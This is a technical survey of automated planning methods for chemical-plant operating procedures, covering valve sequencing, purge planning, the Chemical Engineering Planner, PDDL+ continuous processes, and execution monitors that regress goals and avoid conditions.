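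Aelion and Powers removed this restriction in their 1991 planner, which builds on STRIPS. It was the first of these forward planners that could vent a vessel by opening its bleed valve and closing it again. If the planner works on the pressure goal first, it opens the valve and then closes it to meet the valve goal. If it starts with the valve goal, the valve is already closed, so the planner moves on to the pressure, opens the valve and leaves it open. The planner tries both orders but doesn't check every result against all the goals, so it can return the wrong procedure along with the right one, which a final check would prevent.

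Unlike its predecessor, when an action would create an unsafe state, the planner adds a precondition that prevents the danger and looks for actions to achieve that precondition. For the heater, it can add "compressor on" and plan to start the compressor first, even if no goal involves the compressor.

This works only if the new action can come after everything already in the procedure. Suppose the procedure already includes loading a catalyst into a reactor, and heating the reactor is dangerous unless it is dry. The planner can require a dry reactor before heating, but the drying step would then come after loading and might ruin the catalyst. Drying should come before loading, in the part of the procedure that the planner has already built.

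The actions and the representation are adequate in this example, but the search can add steps only at the end of a procedure. Backtracking could reach the correct order if the planner tried drying early enough, but nothing prompts it to do so until heating exposes the hazard.

The same restriction on search causes trouble when two goals have to overlap. Batres and colleagues describe a store tank that contains a bacteria culture and a reactor that needs the culture and a continuous flow of food. The goals are to have the reaction running and the store tank clean. The correct procedure is

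1. move the culture to the reactor;
2. clean the store tank;
3. start the food.

Cleaning the tank first would destroy the culture. Finishing the reaction goal first would start the food too early, because cleaning the tank would then interrupt the reaction. Aelion and Powers's planner can't solve this problem because it completes one goal before turning to the next. Tomita, Hwang and O'Shima's earlier planner could solve it by interleaving goals but, unlike the newer one, couldn't change a unit's state twice.

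Aelion and Powers later moved from generating procedures to evaluating them, and did not remove these limits. *Risk Reduction of Operating Procedures and Process Flowsheets* (1993) uses fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, to find the main sources of risk. The method then changes the plant, the control system or the procedure, often by adding states in which the plant can safely wait. In a pump start-up, these changes reduced the calculated risk by several orders of magnitude.

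### Mixing rules as ordering constraints

Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos took a different approach in 1988, with a planner that builds partially ordered plans of valve operations. They had considered giving each action conditional effects, since opening a valve does nothing unless there is fluid behind it and a difference in pressure. But according to Hutton and colleagues, Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos showed that planning with such actions is NP-hard, and instead chose a method that exploits the structure of chemical plants.

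The planner compares each valve's initial and final positions and adds an action for every difference. It then converts rules about mixing into rules about order. Suppose oxygen flows through valve 1 into a shared pipe, and the final state requires hydrogen to flow through valve 2 into the same pipe. If oxygen and hydrogen must not meet, the planner requires

close valve 1 ≺ open valve 2.

A program can work out these orderings from the layout of the pipes. The planner then generates and tests possible sequences to handle any constraints it couldn't convert. In 1995, Alsop and Macchietto extended the approach to more general safety constraints and to equipment other than valves. Their planner simulated the actions as it ordered them.

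The planner adds actions only where the start and goal differ, so each valve can change position only once. It therefore can't solve the venting problem, in which the valve starts and ends closed. Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos's test case, the regeneration of a catalyst, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the model, the plant may be in the same condition before and after the regeneration, which would leave no differences and so no actions to order. Their method requires the user to divide the procedure into simpler stages, and to choose the route when a chemical could flow through several sets of pipes.

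In 1988, Foulkes and colleagues built an interactive tool that leaves the choice of route to the user. It shows every safe route for a chemical and updates its model of the plant after the user picks one. If the safety constraints block every route, it displays the reason, and the user has to find a way around the problem.

### The purge cycle

In the oxygen and hydrogen example, the ordering constraint is not enough to keep the gases apart, because closing a valve doesn't empty the pipe behind it, and the pipe still contains oxygen when valve 2 opens. Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos's 1990 planner adds purges for such cases.

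To decide which pipes to purge, the planner constructs a *worst-case state*, in which all the new flows have started and none of the old ones have stopped. If a pipe contains a forbidden pair of chemicals in this state, the planner purges that pipe before it starts the new flow. The test is cautious because the worst-case state may never occur.

The planner's mixing rules are *binary* and *qualitative*. They are binary because every forbidden mixture must contain a forbidden pair. If three chemicals are dangerous only when all three are present, the modeler has to forbid at least one safe pair. The rules are qualitative because they either allow two chemicals to mix in any proportion or forbid them from mixing at all, so they can't forbid a flammable mixture while allowing one with too little fuel to burn. Later planners address this second limit by calculating concentrations.

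Even when these rules fit the problem exactly, the planner may never finish. In an example from Batres and colleagues, a plant handles chemicals *a*, *b*, *x* and *y*, which all flow through the same pipe. The pairs *a*–*x*, *a*–*y* and *b*–*y* must not mix. At the start, *a* is flowing to a waste outlet, and the goal is to send *y* to the product outlet. The remaining pairs may mix, which gives this chain:

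```
a --- b --- x --- y
```

Each line joins two chemicals that can safely follow one another through the pipe. Only *b* can follow *a*, and only *x* can come just before *y*, so every safe sequence from *a* to *y* needs at least two purges. The shortest is *a*, *b*, *x*, *y*.

The planner first purges the pipe with *b*, its only choice. It still can't send *y*, because *b* and *y* must not mix, so it needs another purge. Either *a* or *x* can follow *b*, and the planner always takes the first suitable chemical on its list. If that is *a*, the pipe returns to its original contents.

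| Flow through the pipe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe sequence | *a* | *b* | *x* | *y* | finished |
| Endless cycle | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a*, and so on |

No forbidden pair meets in this cycle, so it passes the safety test. The representation is also adequate, and *x* is among the available purges. The fault is in the search, which keeps no record of the pipe's earlier contents and does not backtrack to try the second choice.

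Putting *x* before *a* on the list would solve this problem, but reordering the list doesn't work in general. Suppose five chemicals form a similar chain, *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*–*e*. When the pipe contains *c*, the planner has to choose *d* over *b* to get from *a* to *e*, but *b* over *d* to get from *e* to *a*, so no fixed list works in both directions.

A better remedy is to record which chemicals have already been in the pipe and reject any purge that would reintroduce one. With four chemicals, the planner must then stop after at most three changes, and if it also backtracks, it will find the safe sequence. With many pipes, the search would still end, but it might take a long time.

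Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos showed that many of the planner's individual algorithms run in polynomial time, but left open whether the whole system does. Because of the cycle, the planner can call those algorithms forever, so their polynomial running times don't limit the total time.

Some successors relied on expert knowledge to guide the search. *An Automatic Synthesis System for Start-Up Operating Procedures of Boiler Plants* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2005) reports that Lakshmanan thought large plants would need an expert system to formulate subgoals. The paper's own planner uses a library of known hazards to put goals and actions in a safe order. For example, starting a steam turbine before its preparatory steps can cause water hammer, a damaging surge of water, so the planner puts those steps first. This reduces backtracking, but the library's writers must foresee each hazard and the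 actions that prevent it.

By the mid-1990s, different planners could solve most of these difficulties separately. Soutter found that every technique handled some parts of the problem well and others poorly, and that no existing system could generate all the example procedures in the field's literature.

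## The Chemical Engineering Planner and later plant methods

To combine the strengths of several techniques, Soutter and Chung divided the work of the Chemical Engineering Planner (CEP) among three programs. One chooses and orders actions, one finds routes for fluids through the pipes, and one looks for hazards and repairs them.

### Three programs and one plan

| Part of CEP | Works on | Adds to the plan |
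|---|---|---|
| Planning | An unsolved goal | Steps, causal links and orderings |
| Valve sequencing | A goal about a flow | Goals for individual valves and pumps |
| Hazard avoidance | The whole plan and the restrictions | New steps or preconditions, and limits on variables |

All three programs change the same partially ordered plan, so each can build on the others' changes. If the hazard program inserts a purge, for example, the purge needs a flow of gas, which becomes a goal for the valve-sequencing program. The valve steps for the purge then go through the same checks as any others. Batres and colleagues add that this kind of plan is standard in AI planning, so developers could extend CEP with newer techniques, such as methods for allocating shared equipment.

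CEP describes actions with two kinds of template. An *achieve* template has preconditions and effects, like the actions in the venting example. An *expanded* template links one high-level goal to an equivalent set of lower-level goals. For example, an engineer could define "cooling circuit running" as "inlet valve open, return valve open and pump on". The planner then replaces the high-level goal with these three and finds a supplier for each.

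Engineers describe hazards separately from actions, as restrictions. One restriction forbids starting heat exchanger 1 before pump 1. As an avoid condition, it can be written

φ = (heat exchanger 1 on) ∧ ¬(pump 1 on).

At start-up both machines are off, and starting the exchanger first would make φ true, so the pump has to start first. At shutdown both are on, and stopping the pump first would make φ true, so the exchanger has to stop first. The formula therefore determines the order in both procedures, although the original rule mentions only starting.

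### Why valves need separate treatment

The effect of opening a valve depends on the other valves. In this network, adapted from an example by Batres and colleagues, all six valves start closed. Oxygen can reach the outlet through valves *a*, *b* and *c*, or through *a*, *d*, *g*, *e* and *c*.

```
oxygen ---a---+-----b-----+---c--- outlet
              |           |
              d           e
              |           |
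              +-----g-----+
```

The other five valves have 2⁵ = 32 possible settings, and opening *a* starts a flow to the outlet in only nine of them. An ordinary action template for "open *a*" would need conditional effects to distinguish these cases, and more conditional effects for every other pipe that oxygen could enter. In a plant with 17 valves, the other 16 have 65,536 possible settings.

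CEP avoids this problem by treating the flow itself as the goal. The planner passes "oxygen flows to the outlet" to the valve-sequencing program, which uses a model of how the equipment is connected and how each valve affects the flow across it. Programs of this kind usually work in four stages:

1. They search for a route from the source to the destination, such as *a*, *b*, *c*.
2. They choose valves to close so that the fluid does not stray, in this case *d* and *e*.
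3. They order the operations, for example by closing valves before opening any.
4. They simulate the sequence to check that it is safe.

CEP's valve-sequencing program returns its answer as five goals: *a*, *b* and *c* must be open, and *d* and *e* must be closed. Valves *d* and *e* are already closed in the initial state, so the planner adds only three steps, to open *a*, *b* and *c*.

Suppose the procedure also needs a nitrogen purge through *d*. Opening *d* threatens the causal link that keeps it closed, so the planner has to add a step that closes *d* again, as it did with the bleed valve in the venting problem. The purge should end before oxygen starts flowing, or oxygen will enter the lower pipe. The goals for the final valve positions do not require this order, but a restriction against oxygen in the lower pipe would.

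When one flow has to wait for another, a planner must order the flows as well as find their routes. Batres and colleagues describe a plant in which hydrogen must be flowing and a tank must be full of oxygen at the end of the procedure. The procedure has to fill the tank before it restores the hydrogen flow. CEP's planner can put the flows in this order. Earlier route-finding programs could not, because they were built on the assumption that all the flows could be achieved in parallel or that the user would supply the order.

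The first route may also turn out to be a poor choice. If the program sends oxygen through *d*, *g* and *e*, and hydrogen later needs the lower pipe, it has to go back and choose *b* instead. Other routes are possible but undesirable, such as one that uses a reactor as a pipe. The interactive tool by Foulkes and colleagues stores the normal route for a chemical and searches for another only when the plant cannot run as intended.

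### The evaporator study

In *Generating operating procedures for chemical process plants*, Aylett, Petley and colleagues (1999) tested CEP on a test-rig-scale double-effect evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling it in two vessels. Vapor from the first vessel heats the second, which runs at a lower pressure so its contents boil at a lower temperature. The study was part of the INT-OP project at the Universities of Salford and Loughborough and was meant to go beyond the "toy" problems that earlier AI planners had solved for chemical plants.

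The researchers had to describe the rig, write the action templates, define the safety restrictions and specify the problem. Planning for an evaporator uses all three parts of CEP because the liquid, steam and vapor need routes, the second vessel has no vapor to heat it until the first is boiling, and heating an empty vessel could damage it. An engineer could express this last danger as the restriction "steam on and vessel empty".

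CEP generated procedures for the rig, but the study's abstract gives no plan lengths or running times. The result is evidence that engineers can describe real equipment in CEP's terms, but it doesn't show that the planner is fast enough for a full-sized plant. Aylett and colleagues gave particular attention to the modeling, which someone would have to repeat for every new plant.

### Adding time and quantities

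Batres and colleagues note that CEP does not allocate resources or model the plant numerically. Lee and colleagues also criticize its lack of numerical information. Like earlier planners with qualitative mixing rules, CEP cannot distinguish a flammable mixture from a harmless one. It can plan to open a drain but cannot calculate how long to leave it open.

The boiler planner by Lee and colleagues includes amounts and waiting times in its plans. It estimates temperatures, pressures and flows with simple linear equations, which plant operators can also use. In a test on part of a real boiler plant, it produced an 18-step procedure for starting the steam turbine that drives the furnace's air fan and for lighting the burner. Two of the steps are three-minute waits while condensed water drains. The last two open the atomizing-steam and fuel-oil valves so that the steam temperature rises by 55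 °C per hour.

Three valves appear twice in the procedure. One of them, the turbine's warming-up valve, is closed at both the start and the end, like the bleed valve in the venting problem. The procedure opens the main steam valve immediately after the warming-up valve, although a turbine takes time to warm up. An experienced operator would probably know to wait, but the written steps do not require it.

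Other planners use a separate simulation to calculate the plant's behavior. In one design that Batres and colleagues describe, the program divides the plant into groups of equipment bounded by remotely controlled valves. Each group manages its own stock of material, but a plant-wide manager takes priority if both try to operate the same valve. Some valves have numerical conditions, such as one that may open only when a pressure reading exceeds 75 kgf/cm² and a temperature reading exceeds 175 °C. The finished procedure includes these conditions, so operators or controllers check the actual readings before each step instead of assuming the previous step worked.

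Asprey, Batres and two colleagues went further in 1999 with a method that looks for the fastest safe procedure. Their test case was the start-up of a process that makes acrylic acid. A 50 m³ vessel at 500 K is full of air at atmospheric pressure. Three valves, each either open or shut, admit air, steam and propylene at 0.5 moles per second, and a pressure controller lets gas out. The procedure has to reach the required mixture without making a flammable one on the way. The simulation tracks the partial pressure *p* of each gas, which changes at the rate

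d*p*/d*t* = (*RT*/*V*)(*αN* − *F*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *V* the volume of the vessel, *N* the feed rate and *F* the rate at which that gas leaves. The value of *α* is 1 if the feed valve is open and 0 if it is shut.

The method runs one search inside another. The outer search picks the length of a time step, which must be long enough for a real valve to open and close. An earlier method without this limit could produce a plan that opened a valve by 0.05% for 0.3 seconds. For each step length, the inner search uses A* to look for a series of valve settings that reaches the target within the flammability limit. The outer search then tries other lengths to reduce the total time. Three valves allow eight settings per step, so a ten-step procedure has 8¹⁰ possibilities, or more than a billion.

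Step length also affects safety, because the formula applies the flammability limit to the mixture at each numbered step. Propylene burns in air at concentrations between roughly 2% and 11%. If only propylene enters the vessel and mixes completely at constant pressure, it reaches 2% after about 50 seconds, 11% after nearly five minutes and 14% after six. A program that used six-minute steps and checked only their endpoints would accept this procedure, although the mixture would be flammable for almost four minutes. To avoid this error, the program would also have to check the simulated mixture within each step.

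The fastest procedure also tends to keep the mixture close to the flammability limit, so a small error in the limit can make the procedure unsafe. Asprey and colleagues represented the limit with a smooth curve fitted to experimental data. Batres and colleagues note that a safety margin would be easy to add.

Early in a plant's design, engineers may not have the data for such a simulation. Vianna (1995), in *Qualitative Reasoning Methodology for the Generation of Process Plant Operating Procedures*, used a graph of how process variables affect one another instead of exact equations. The method supported start-up planning for a network of heat exchangers, and for a reactor with an exchanger that heats the feed with the reactor's outgoing product. It could also identify when a plant needed different connections or equipment to start. The reactor system, for instance, has no hot product until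 the reaction begins, so it needs another source of heat if the reaction requires a hot feed.

### Analyzing procedures for mistakes

CEP removes hazards while it builds a procedure. Another approach generates the procedure first and analyzes its safety afterwards. It was developed for batch plants, which make their product in separate lots. Viswanathan, Johnsson and colleagues (1998) observe in *Automating operating procedure synthesis for batch processes* that staff often spend considerable time writing and checking the procedures. Their method uses Grafcet, a graphical notation for steps and the conditions for moving from one to the next.

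Viswanathan, in *A hierarchical model-based intelligent systems framework*, combined this method with hazard analysis:

1. A program called iTOPS finds paths for the materials, assigns equipment and works out the sequence of operations.
2. A second program carries out a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which considers how each part of the process could depart from its intended behavior and what would happen next.
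3. For the most serious cases, a detailed numerical model and an optimization program look for another way to operate the plant that prevents the problem or reduces its effects.

The operator receives a procedure that includes the resulting changes. Viswanathan reports successful tests on several industrial cases, but the dissertation's abstract gives no measurements.

A plan avoids φ only if the operator carries out its steps as written, whereas HAZOP also covers mistakes in carrying them out. *Computer-aided hazard identification of batch operations* (Palmer, 2008) describes CHECKOP, a program that works out what would happen if an operator left out an instruction or carried it out too early or too late. The table applies the test for omitted instructions to the methane and chlorine start-up, in the order compressor, heater, methane, chlorine.

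| Step left out | Result of the other three steps | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Start compressor | The heater runs without the compressor | Yes |
| Start heater | Methane and chlorine mix in a cold system | Yes |
| Start methane | Chlorine runs alone | If someone then adds methane |
| Start chlorine | Methane runs alone | No |

The original procedure is safe throughout, but omitting either of the first two steps leads to a hazard. If the operator forgets the methane, the danger comes from the obvious correction. A planner's guarantee does not cover omitted steps, because every linearization contains all the steps.

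### Methods based on automata

Some later methods compute the plant's possible states in advance. They describe each piece of equipment as an automaton and combine these into one large automaton for the whole plant. The heater and compressor have two states each, so the combined automaton has four. Removing "heater on and compressor off" leaves three, which form a line:

```
both off <---> compressor on, heater off <---> both on
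```

The program can also remove traps. Supervisory control produces a set of permitted actions for every remaining state, rather than the single procedure a planner would return, so a controller can respond to a delay by choosing another permitted action.

The drawback is that the number of states grows rapidly as the plant gets larger, which is also why the first state graphs failed. *Synthesis and Validation of Operating Procedures Based on Untimed Automata* (Chen and Chang, 2019) uses automata that can also store variables, and divides the operation into stages. Each stage needs a smaller search, but the engineer has to choose suitable stages.

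張 (2019), in *Design Approach to Synthesize Validate and Evaluate Operating Procedures*, uses timed automata, which include clocks, and checks the resulting procedures in Aspen Plus Dynamics, a detailed process simulator. The method represents each procedure as a sequential function chart, a diagram of steps and the conditions for moving between them. If the simulations show that every chart is unsafe or unworkable, the engineer changes the specifications and applies the method again. 張 successfully applied the method to the start-up of a flash drum (which separates vapor from liquid), a distillation column, and a column that combines distillation with a reaction.

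The two models complement each other because the automaton can represent many sequences of events but simplifies the physics, while the simulator calculates the physics for one procedure at a time. A successful simulation can still miss a hazard that appears only when a valve is slow or the feed has a different composition.

### Use in industry

By 2002, research had gone on for about 30 years, but Batres and colleagues knew of only a few reports of industrial deployment. Expert engineers and plant staff still wrote the procedures. Jarvis (1997), in *Integration of classical and model-based technologies for the automated synthesis of plans*, similarly found that classical planners were not widely used in industry, although model-based planners had succeeded on a number of industrial problems.

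There is more evidence of trials than of regular use. Viswanathan and Lee and colleagues tested prototypes on industrial examples, and a 1994 paper by Crooks, Evans and Macchietto concerns an application in the nuclear industry. The company Hazid Technologies helped fund Palmer's work on checking procedures. The most recent methods described here come from university research in 2019, so they give little indication of how many plants use automatic planning today.

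Plants need written procedures. American regulations require accurate ones for processes with highly hazardous chemicals, and Japanese refineries have to shut down every two years for inspection and maintenance. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Operating procedures* calls for comprehensive written procedures that match what operators actually do.

Cost may be one obstacle. A refinery that shuts down every two years uses its full start-up procedure only about five times a decade, but engineers would have to build a model of the plant and update it after every modification. Batres and colleagues cite an estimate that better control of start-ups, shutdowns and changes in product grade could be worth about $100 million a year worldwide. Automatic planning could provide only part of that benefit, and that part would be spread across the whole industry.

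Unexpected events are another obstacle. If a raw material runs out, a finished plan may no longer apply, and conditions can change again while the program replans. Batres and colleagues therefore recommend interactive tools over fully automatic ones.

Operators also need a reason to trust the procedures they are given. Existing procedures are often ambiguous or out of date, so staff rely on experience instead. Batres and colleagues argue that a procedure should explain how and why to carry out each action, as well as when. *What are intelligent procedures and how can they be developed* presents a method based on a systematic analysis of human error, in which procedure writers identify the risks and put each warning where the operator needs it.

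A planner like CEP already holds some of this information. In the venting procedure, the causal link from *open* to *vent* records why the valve must be open and for how long. A restriction records why the pump must start before the heat exchanger. If the program prints only a numbered list of actions, it leaves out both reasons.

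## Hazards missing from the planner's model

Even if every state in a planned procedure is safe, carrying it out is guaranteed to be safe only if four things are true of the plant.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Each action is instantaneous, and nothing changes between actions | A vessel overheats halfway through a heating step |
| Each action has its predicted effect | The compressor doesn't start when the operator presses the button |
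| Nothing else changes the plant | The compressor stops by itself while the heater is on |
| The model is correct, and its avoid conditions cover every hazard | The model leaves out the rise in pressure when the vessel heats up |

If any premise is false, the plant can enter a hazardous state that appears nowhere in the plan.

### Danger between two safe states

Suppose a vessel is at 80 °C, must never reach 100 °C and must end at 90 °C. A single action, *treat*, heats it by 2 °C a minute for 15 minutes and then cools it to 90 °C. The plan contains only two states, 80 °C before the action and 90 °C after it. The avoid condition, "temperature at least 100 °C", is false in both. But after *t* minutes of heating the temperature is

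*T*(*t*) = 80 + 2*t*,

which reaches 100 °C at minute 10 and 110 °C at minute 15. If the vessel then cools by 4 °C a minute, it remains at or above the limit until minute 17.5.

Splitting *treat* into *heat* and *cool* would expose this hazard, because the plan would then include the state at 110 °C. That works only because the temperature peaks when one action ends and the other begins. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes a case where splitting doesn't help. A solar-powered lander, based on the Mars probe Beagle 2, has to make two observations before a deadline without letting its battery fall below a safety threshold. In one plan the battery starts at 45% and drops to about 20%. The low point comes 2.95 hours after dawn, when rising solar power first matches the instruments' demand. No activity starts or ends at that moment, so a planner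 that checks the battery only at the ends of activities would miss the low point.

### Processes and events in PDDL+

PDDL+, Fox and Long's planning language, separates the planner's actions from changes that happen by themselves. A *process* changes a number continuously while its condition holds. An *event* makes an instantaneous change as soon as its condition becomes true. The vessel needs the following descriptions, along with similar actions for switching the heater off and the cooling on and off.

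| Kind | Name | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | switch heater on | heater off | heater on |
| Process | heating | heater on | temperature rises by 2 °C a minute |
| Process | cooling | cooling on | temperature falls by 4 °C a minute |
| Event | overheat | temperature at least 100 °C | "overheated" becomes true |

The goal is now a temperature of 90 °C with "overheated" false, and once "overheated" becomes true, no action can make it false. If the plan heats for 15 minutes and then cools, the event happens at minute 10 and the plan fails. A plan that switches the heater off after five minutes reaches 90 °C directly, without triggering the event.

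The event must happen as soon as its condition is true, or the planner could cool the vessel before "overheated" became true. Fox and Long therefore add a clock that runs whenever an event's condition is true and require it to stay at zero, so no time can pass and no action can happen until the event has taken place. A process likewise starts as soon as its condition is true and stops as soon as the condition is false, as *CASP Solutions for Planning in Hybrid Domains* (2017) explains with a thermostat.

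A PDDL+ plan lists only the actions, so a plan checker has to work out which events occur. Fox and Long prove that no program can do this for every plan. A chain of events can imitate any computer program, and a plan's validity can depend on whether that program ever stops. Deciding whether a program stops is the halting problem, which is undecidable. In practice, the modeler can avoid this difficulty by ruling out events that trigger other events and using only polynomials and some exponentials to describe continuous change. The plan checker VAL can then simulate the processes numerically.

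A planner can also divide time into equal steps. In the version of the language used by *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026), every action happens at a multiple of a fixed interval δ, and the states at those times determine whether the plan is valid. As with the six-minute steps in the propylene example, a hazard can fall between two states. If δ were half an hour, the lander's lowest charge would come between the states at 2.5 and 3 hours.

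Including continuous change in the model can also show that no safe plan exists. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) tries to explain such failures by identifying waypoints that any plan would have to reach. For example, if the vessel's contents reacted only above 105 °C, that temperature would be a waypoint, and an engineer could see that it conflicts with the limit.

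### Places to wait or retreat

Even an exact model of heating and cooling doesn't help if a valve jams. The operator needs time to find out what happened, and some states allow more time than others. Fusillo and Powers's 1987 planner used *stationary states* for this purpose. Batres and colleagues describe a stationary state as one that lies between the start and the goal, changes slowly, and lets the plant wait for the next operation. Such a state may be available when two opposite operations run at once. For instance, a distillation column can boil its liquid while condensing the vapor and returning all of it to the column.

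The time left to act depends on the rate of change. At 90 °C, a vessel warming by 0.1 °C a minute takes 100 minutes to reach its 100 °C limit, whereas one warming by 2 °C a minute takes five. An avoid condition treats the two states alike, since both are below the limit.

Stationary states also divide a long start-up into shorter planning problems, and they give operators somewhere to retreat in an emergency, perhaps by shutting down one section while the rest keeps running. A stationary state must be safe, and the plant must also be able to continue from it without passing through a hazard.

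In *A Framework for Flexible Start/Stop Operation of Electrified Chemical Processes*, Mercer and Baldea (2026) look for stand-by states for plants that might shut down when the power grid needs electricity. A stand-by state must have no material flows or energy inputs, which rules out the boiling column, and must keep all variables within safety limits. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding which states a continuous system can reach, to explore the routes into shutdown and back to operation.

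### Checking the plant during execution

One of the plant planners attaches conditions on plant readings to its valves, and these conditions also protect against failed actions. For example, if the compressor fails to start, a heater step that requires normal pressure at the compressor outlet will not begin. According to Batres and colleagues, each step in that planner's procedures is running, holding, paused, complete or stopped. "Holding" means the plant is deliberately waiting in an intermediate state, such as a stationary one.

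A check at the start of a step can't detect a compressor that stops five minutes later. *Plan Recovery in Factory Automation Domain* (Wang and Sastry, 1998) therefore distinguishes *interlock conditions*, which must hold when a step begins, from *safety conditions*, which must hold until it ends. For the heater, "compressor on" should be both.

Readings can also be ambiguous. Wang and Sastry give the example of a clamp stuck between open and closed, whose exact position the sensors can't determine. A robot's signal that it has finished its program may last only two seconds, so if the robot breaks down just afterwards, the signal can be gone before recovery starts. The controller then has no evidence that the robot finished, and repeating a weld may not be allowed.

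Repairs can also leave an assembly line in a state its controller doesn't recognize. Wang and Sastry examined the control programs of working assembly lines and found that they generally covered only normal operation, but workers who fix a machine often open or close its clamps by hand. Wang and Sastry propose a recovery program that works backward from a recognized state to the current one without violating the constraints on each activity. It suggests any plan it finds to the operator. If it finds none, it lists the unexpected readings, and the operator can correct them or declare them acceptable. Declaring them acceptable lets production continue despite a faulty sensor, but an operator could also override a correct reading by mistake. The work was preliminary, and they report no test of the recovery program.

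### Recovery in a refinery

During a serious upset, a refinery can behave in ways that no available model covers. *Applying a Procedural and Reactive Approach to Abnormal Situations in Refinery Control* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 1998) describes the Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System (AEGIS), a prototype built at Honeywell for these situations. AEGIS selects from a library of written procedures according to current conditions. Krebsbach and Musliner chose not to generate long plans because most would be out of date almost immediately, as they explain in *A Refinery Immobot for Abnormal Situation Management*.

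The procedures contain four kinds of action. *Compensatory* actions, such as reducing the feed or adding steam, move the plant to a safe state even if no one yet knows the cause. *Diagnostic* actions look for the cause, *recovery* actions return the plant to normal operation, and *communication* actions keep the operators informed.

One example concerns a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Carbon builds up on its catalyst, and a stream of air burns the carbon off. If part of the air supply fails, the operator's standard procedure is to lower the temperature to 930 °F, stop two secondary feeds, cut the main feed to 20,000 barrels a day and add pure oxygen up to 30% enrichment. This procedure is safe and easy to follow, but it reduces production more than necessary.

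An experienced operator calculates the response instead:

1. Work out how much oxygen the lost air contained.
2. Replace as much of it as the 30% limit allows.
3. Convert the remaining shortage into the amount of carbon it would have burned.
4. Reduce each feed to match, and set the temperature for the carbon that remains.

If the plant has lost 10 tonnes of oxygen an hour and can replace 6, it only has to cut the carbon that the other 4 tonnes would have burned. Krebsbach and Musliner call this kind of calculation a "mini-model". It covers the few quantities that matter in one emergency, so it can be useful even without a reliable model of the whole plant.

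AEGIS can also check later whether an action worked. Actions vary widely in how long they take to show an effect, and busy operators often forget to check. Plant staff considered this automatic follow-up one of the most useful features.

To react quickly, AEGIS waits until it reaches a goal before choosing a procedure for it, so it can't guarantee in advance that the whole sequence avoids φ. Two procedures running in parallel could each be safe alone but hazardous together, like the unordered heater and compressor steps. The prototype handled several failures of the air system on a simulator used to train refinery staff, but Krebsbach and Musliner say that the prototype had less knowledge than "even a rookie" operator.

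### A monitor for partially ordered plans

If the plant has departed from the plan but the model is still reliable, the remaining steps may still work. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) presents a monitor that checks whether they will and selects the next action. The monitor treats a plan as *viable* in the current state if a final part of at least one of its linearizations can run from that state and reach the goal.

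To find the conditions for this, the monitor regresses the goal backward through the plan. For a set of facts ψ and an action *a* that makes none of them false, the result is

(ψ \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

In the venting problem, the goal is atmospheric pressure with the valve closed. Regressing it through *close*, *vent* and *open* gives the following conditions.

| Remaining steps | What must be true now | Next action |
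|---|---|---|
| close | atmospheric pressure, valve open | close |
| vent, close | valve open | vent |
| open, vent, close | valve closed | open |

If the valve falls shut while the vessel is venting, the condition in the bottom row becomes true and the monitor opens the valve again. If someone has already opened the valve, the monitor skips that step. When several conditions hold, it chooses the one with the fewest remaining steps.

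In a plan with unordered steps, the program regresses the goal through each step that could come last, removes that step and repeats the process on the rest. Orderings that end with the same steps share this work. The program then combines all the resulting conditions into a decision diagram, which tests one fact at a time until it reaches an action.

Muise and colleagues compared this method with a standard monitor that checks the conditions for a single sequence one by one. On problems from five planning-competition domains, the decision diagram was 2 to 17 times faster, with an average of 6. They tested 500 random states per problem and used plans with only one linearization, so the speedup came from the diagram and not from the partial order. The time saved was sometimes only milliseconds.

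With a partially ordered plan, the monitor could continue from between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as with a single sequence. This ratio is approximate because the count includes states that can never occur. In artificial problems whose steps were all unordered, both the advantage and the number of conditions grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the method became impractical beyond about 15 steps.

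Another artificial test made random facts false during execution. The new monitor always reached the goal, while the standard monitor's success rate approached zero as the plans grew longer. But the standard monitor followed an unfavorable order of actions chosen by a forward planner, and one other order would have succeeded every time.

### When the monitor skips a safety step

These problems had no avoid conditions. When a problem has one, a monitor that checks only whether the goal is reachable can lead the plant into a hazard, even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a pipe contains methane, the goal is to have chlorine flowing through it, and the avoid condition φ is "methane in pipe and chlorine on". The plan is to purge the pipe and then start the chlorine. The only precondition for starting the chlorine is that it is off, and purging has no preconditions.

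At the start, the chlorine is off, so the final step can already run and reach the goal. The monitor selects the shortest remaining part of the plan, so it skips the purge and sends chlorine into the methane. The purge was in the plan only to avoid φ, and neither the goal nor any precondition requires it. If the planner had repaired the hazard by adding "no methane in pipe" as a precondition of starting the chlorine, regression would have kept that condition. A repair that only orders the two steps adds no condition for the monitor to check.

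The solution is to regress "not φ" along with the goal. As before, R(ψ, *a*) is the regression of ψ through action *a*. For an empty remainder, the monitor should require

*C*() = *G* ∧ ¬φ,

and for an action *a* followed by the steps π,

*C*(*a*, π) = pre(*a*) ∧ ¬φ ∧ R(*C*(π), *a*).

This condition is true in the current state exactly when the remaining steps can run, reach the goal and avoid φ in every state from the current one onward.

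| Remaining steps | Condition from the goal alone | Condition with φ |
|---|---|---|
| none | chlorine on | chlorine on, no methane in pipe |
| start chlorine | chlorine off | chlorine off, no methane in pipe |
| purge, start chlorine | chlorine off | chlorine off |

With methane in the pipe, only the bottom condition in the last column holds, so the monitor starts with the purge. If methane leaks back in before the chlorine starts, the monitor purges again. The added conditions can contain "or", which Muise and colleagues' sets of facts can't represent. A decision diagram can represent them, though it may become larger.

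If the plant is already in a hazardous state, *C* is false for every remainder. If the current state is exempt, just as a planner can exempt *s*₀, the monitor can take a step that ends the hazard immediately, provided the plan contains one.

Even the stronger monitor acts only after something has changed, so when the compressor stops while the heater is on, the hazard exists before the monitor can respond. The plant needs a device that cuts off the heater automatically, and the model has to allow for the short time the device takes to act. If the planner instead avoided every state from which one outside event would cause a hazard, it would have to keep the heater off forever, because regressing φ through "compressor stops" gives "heater on".

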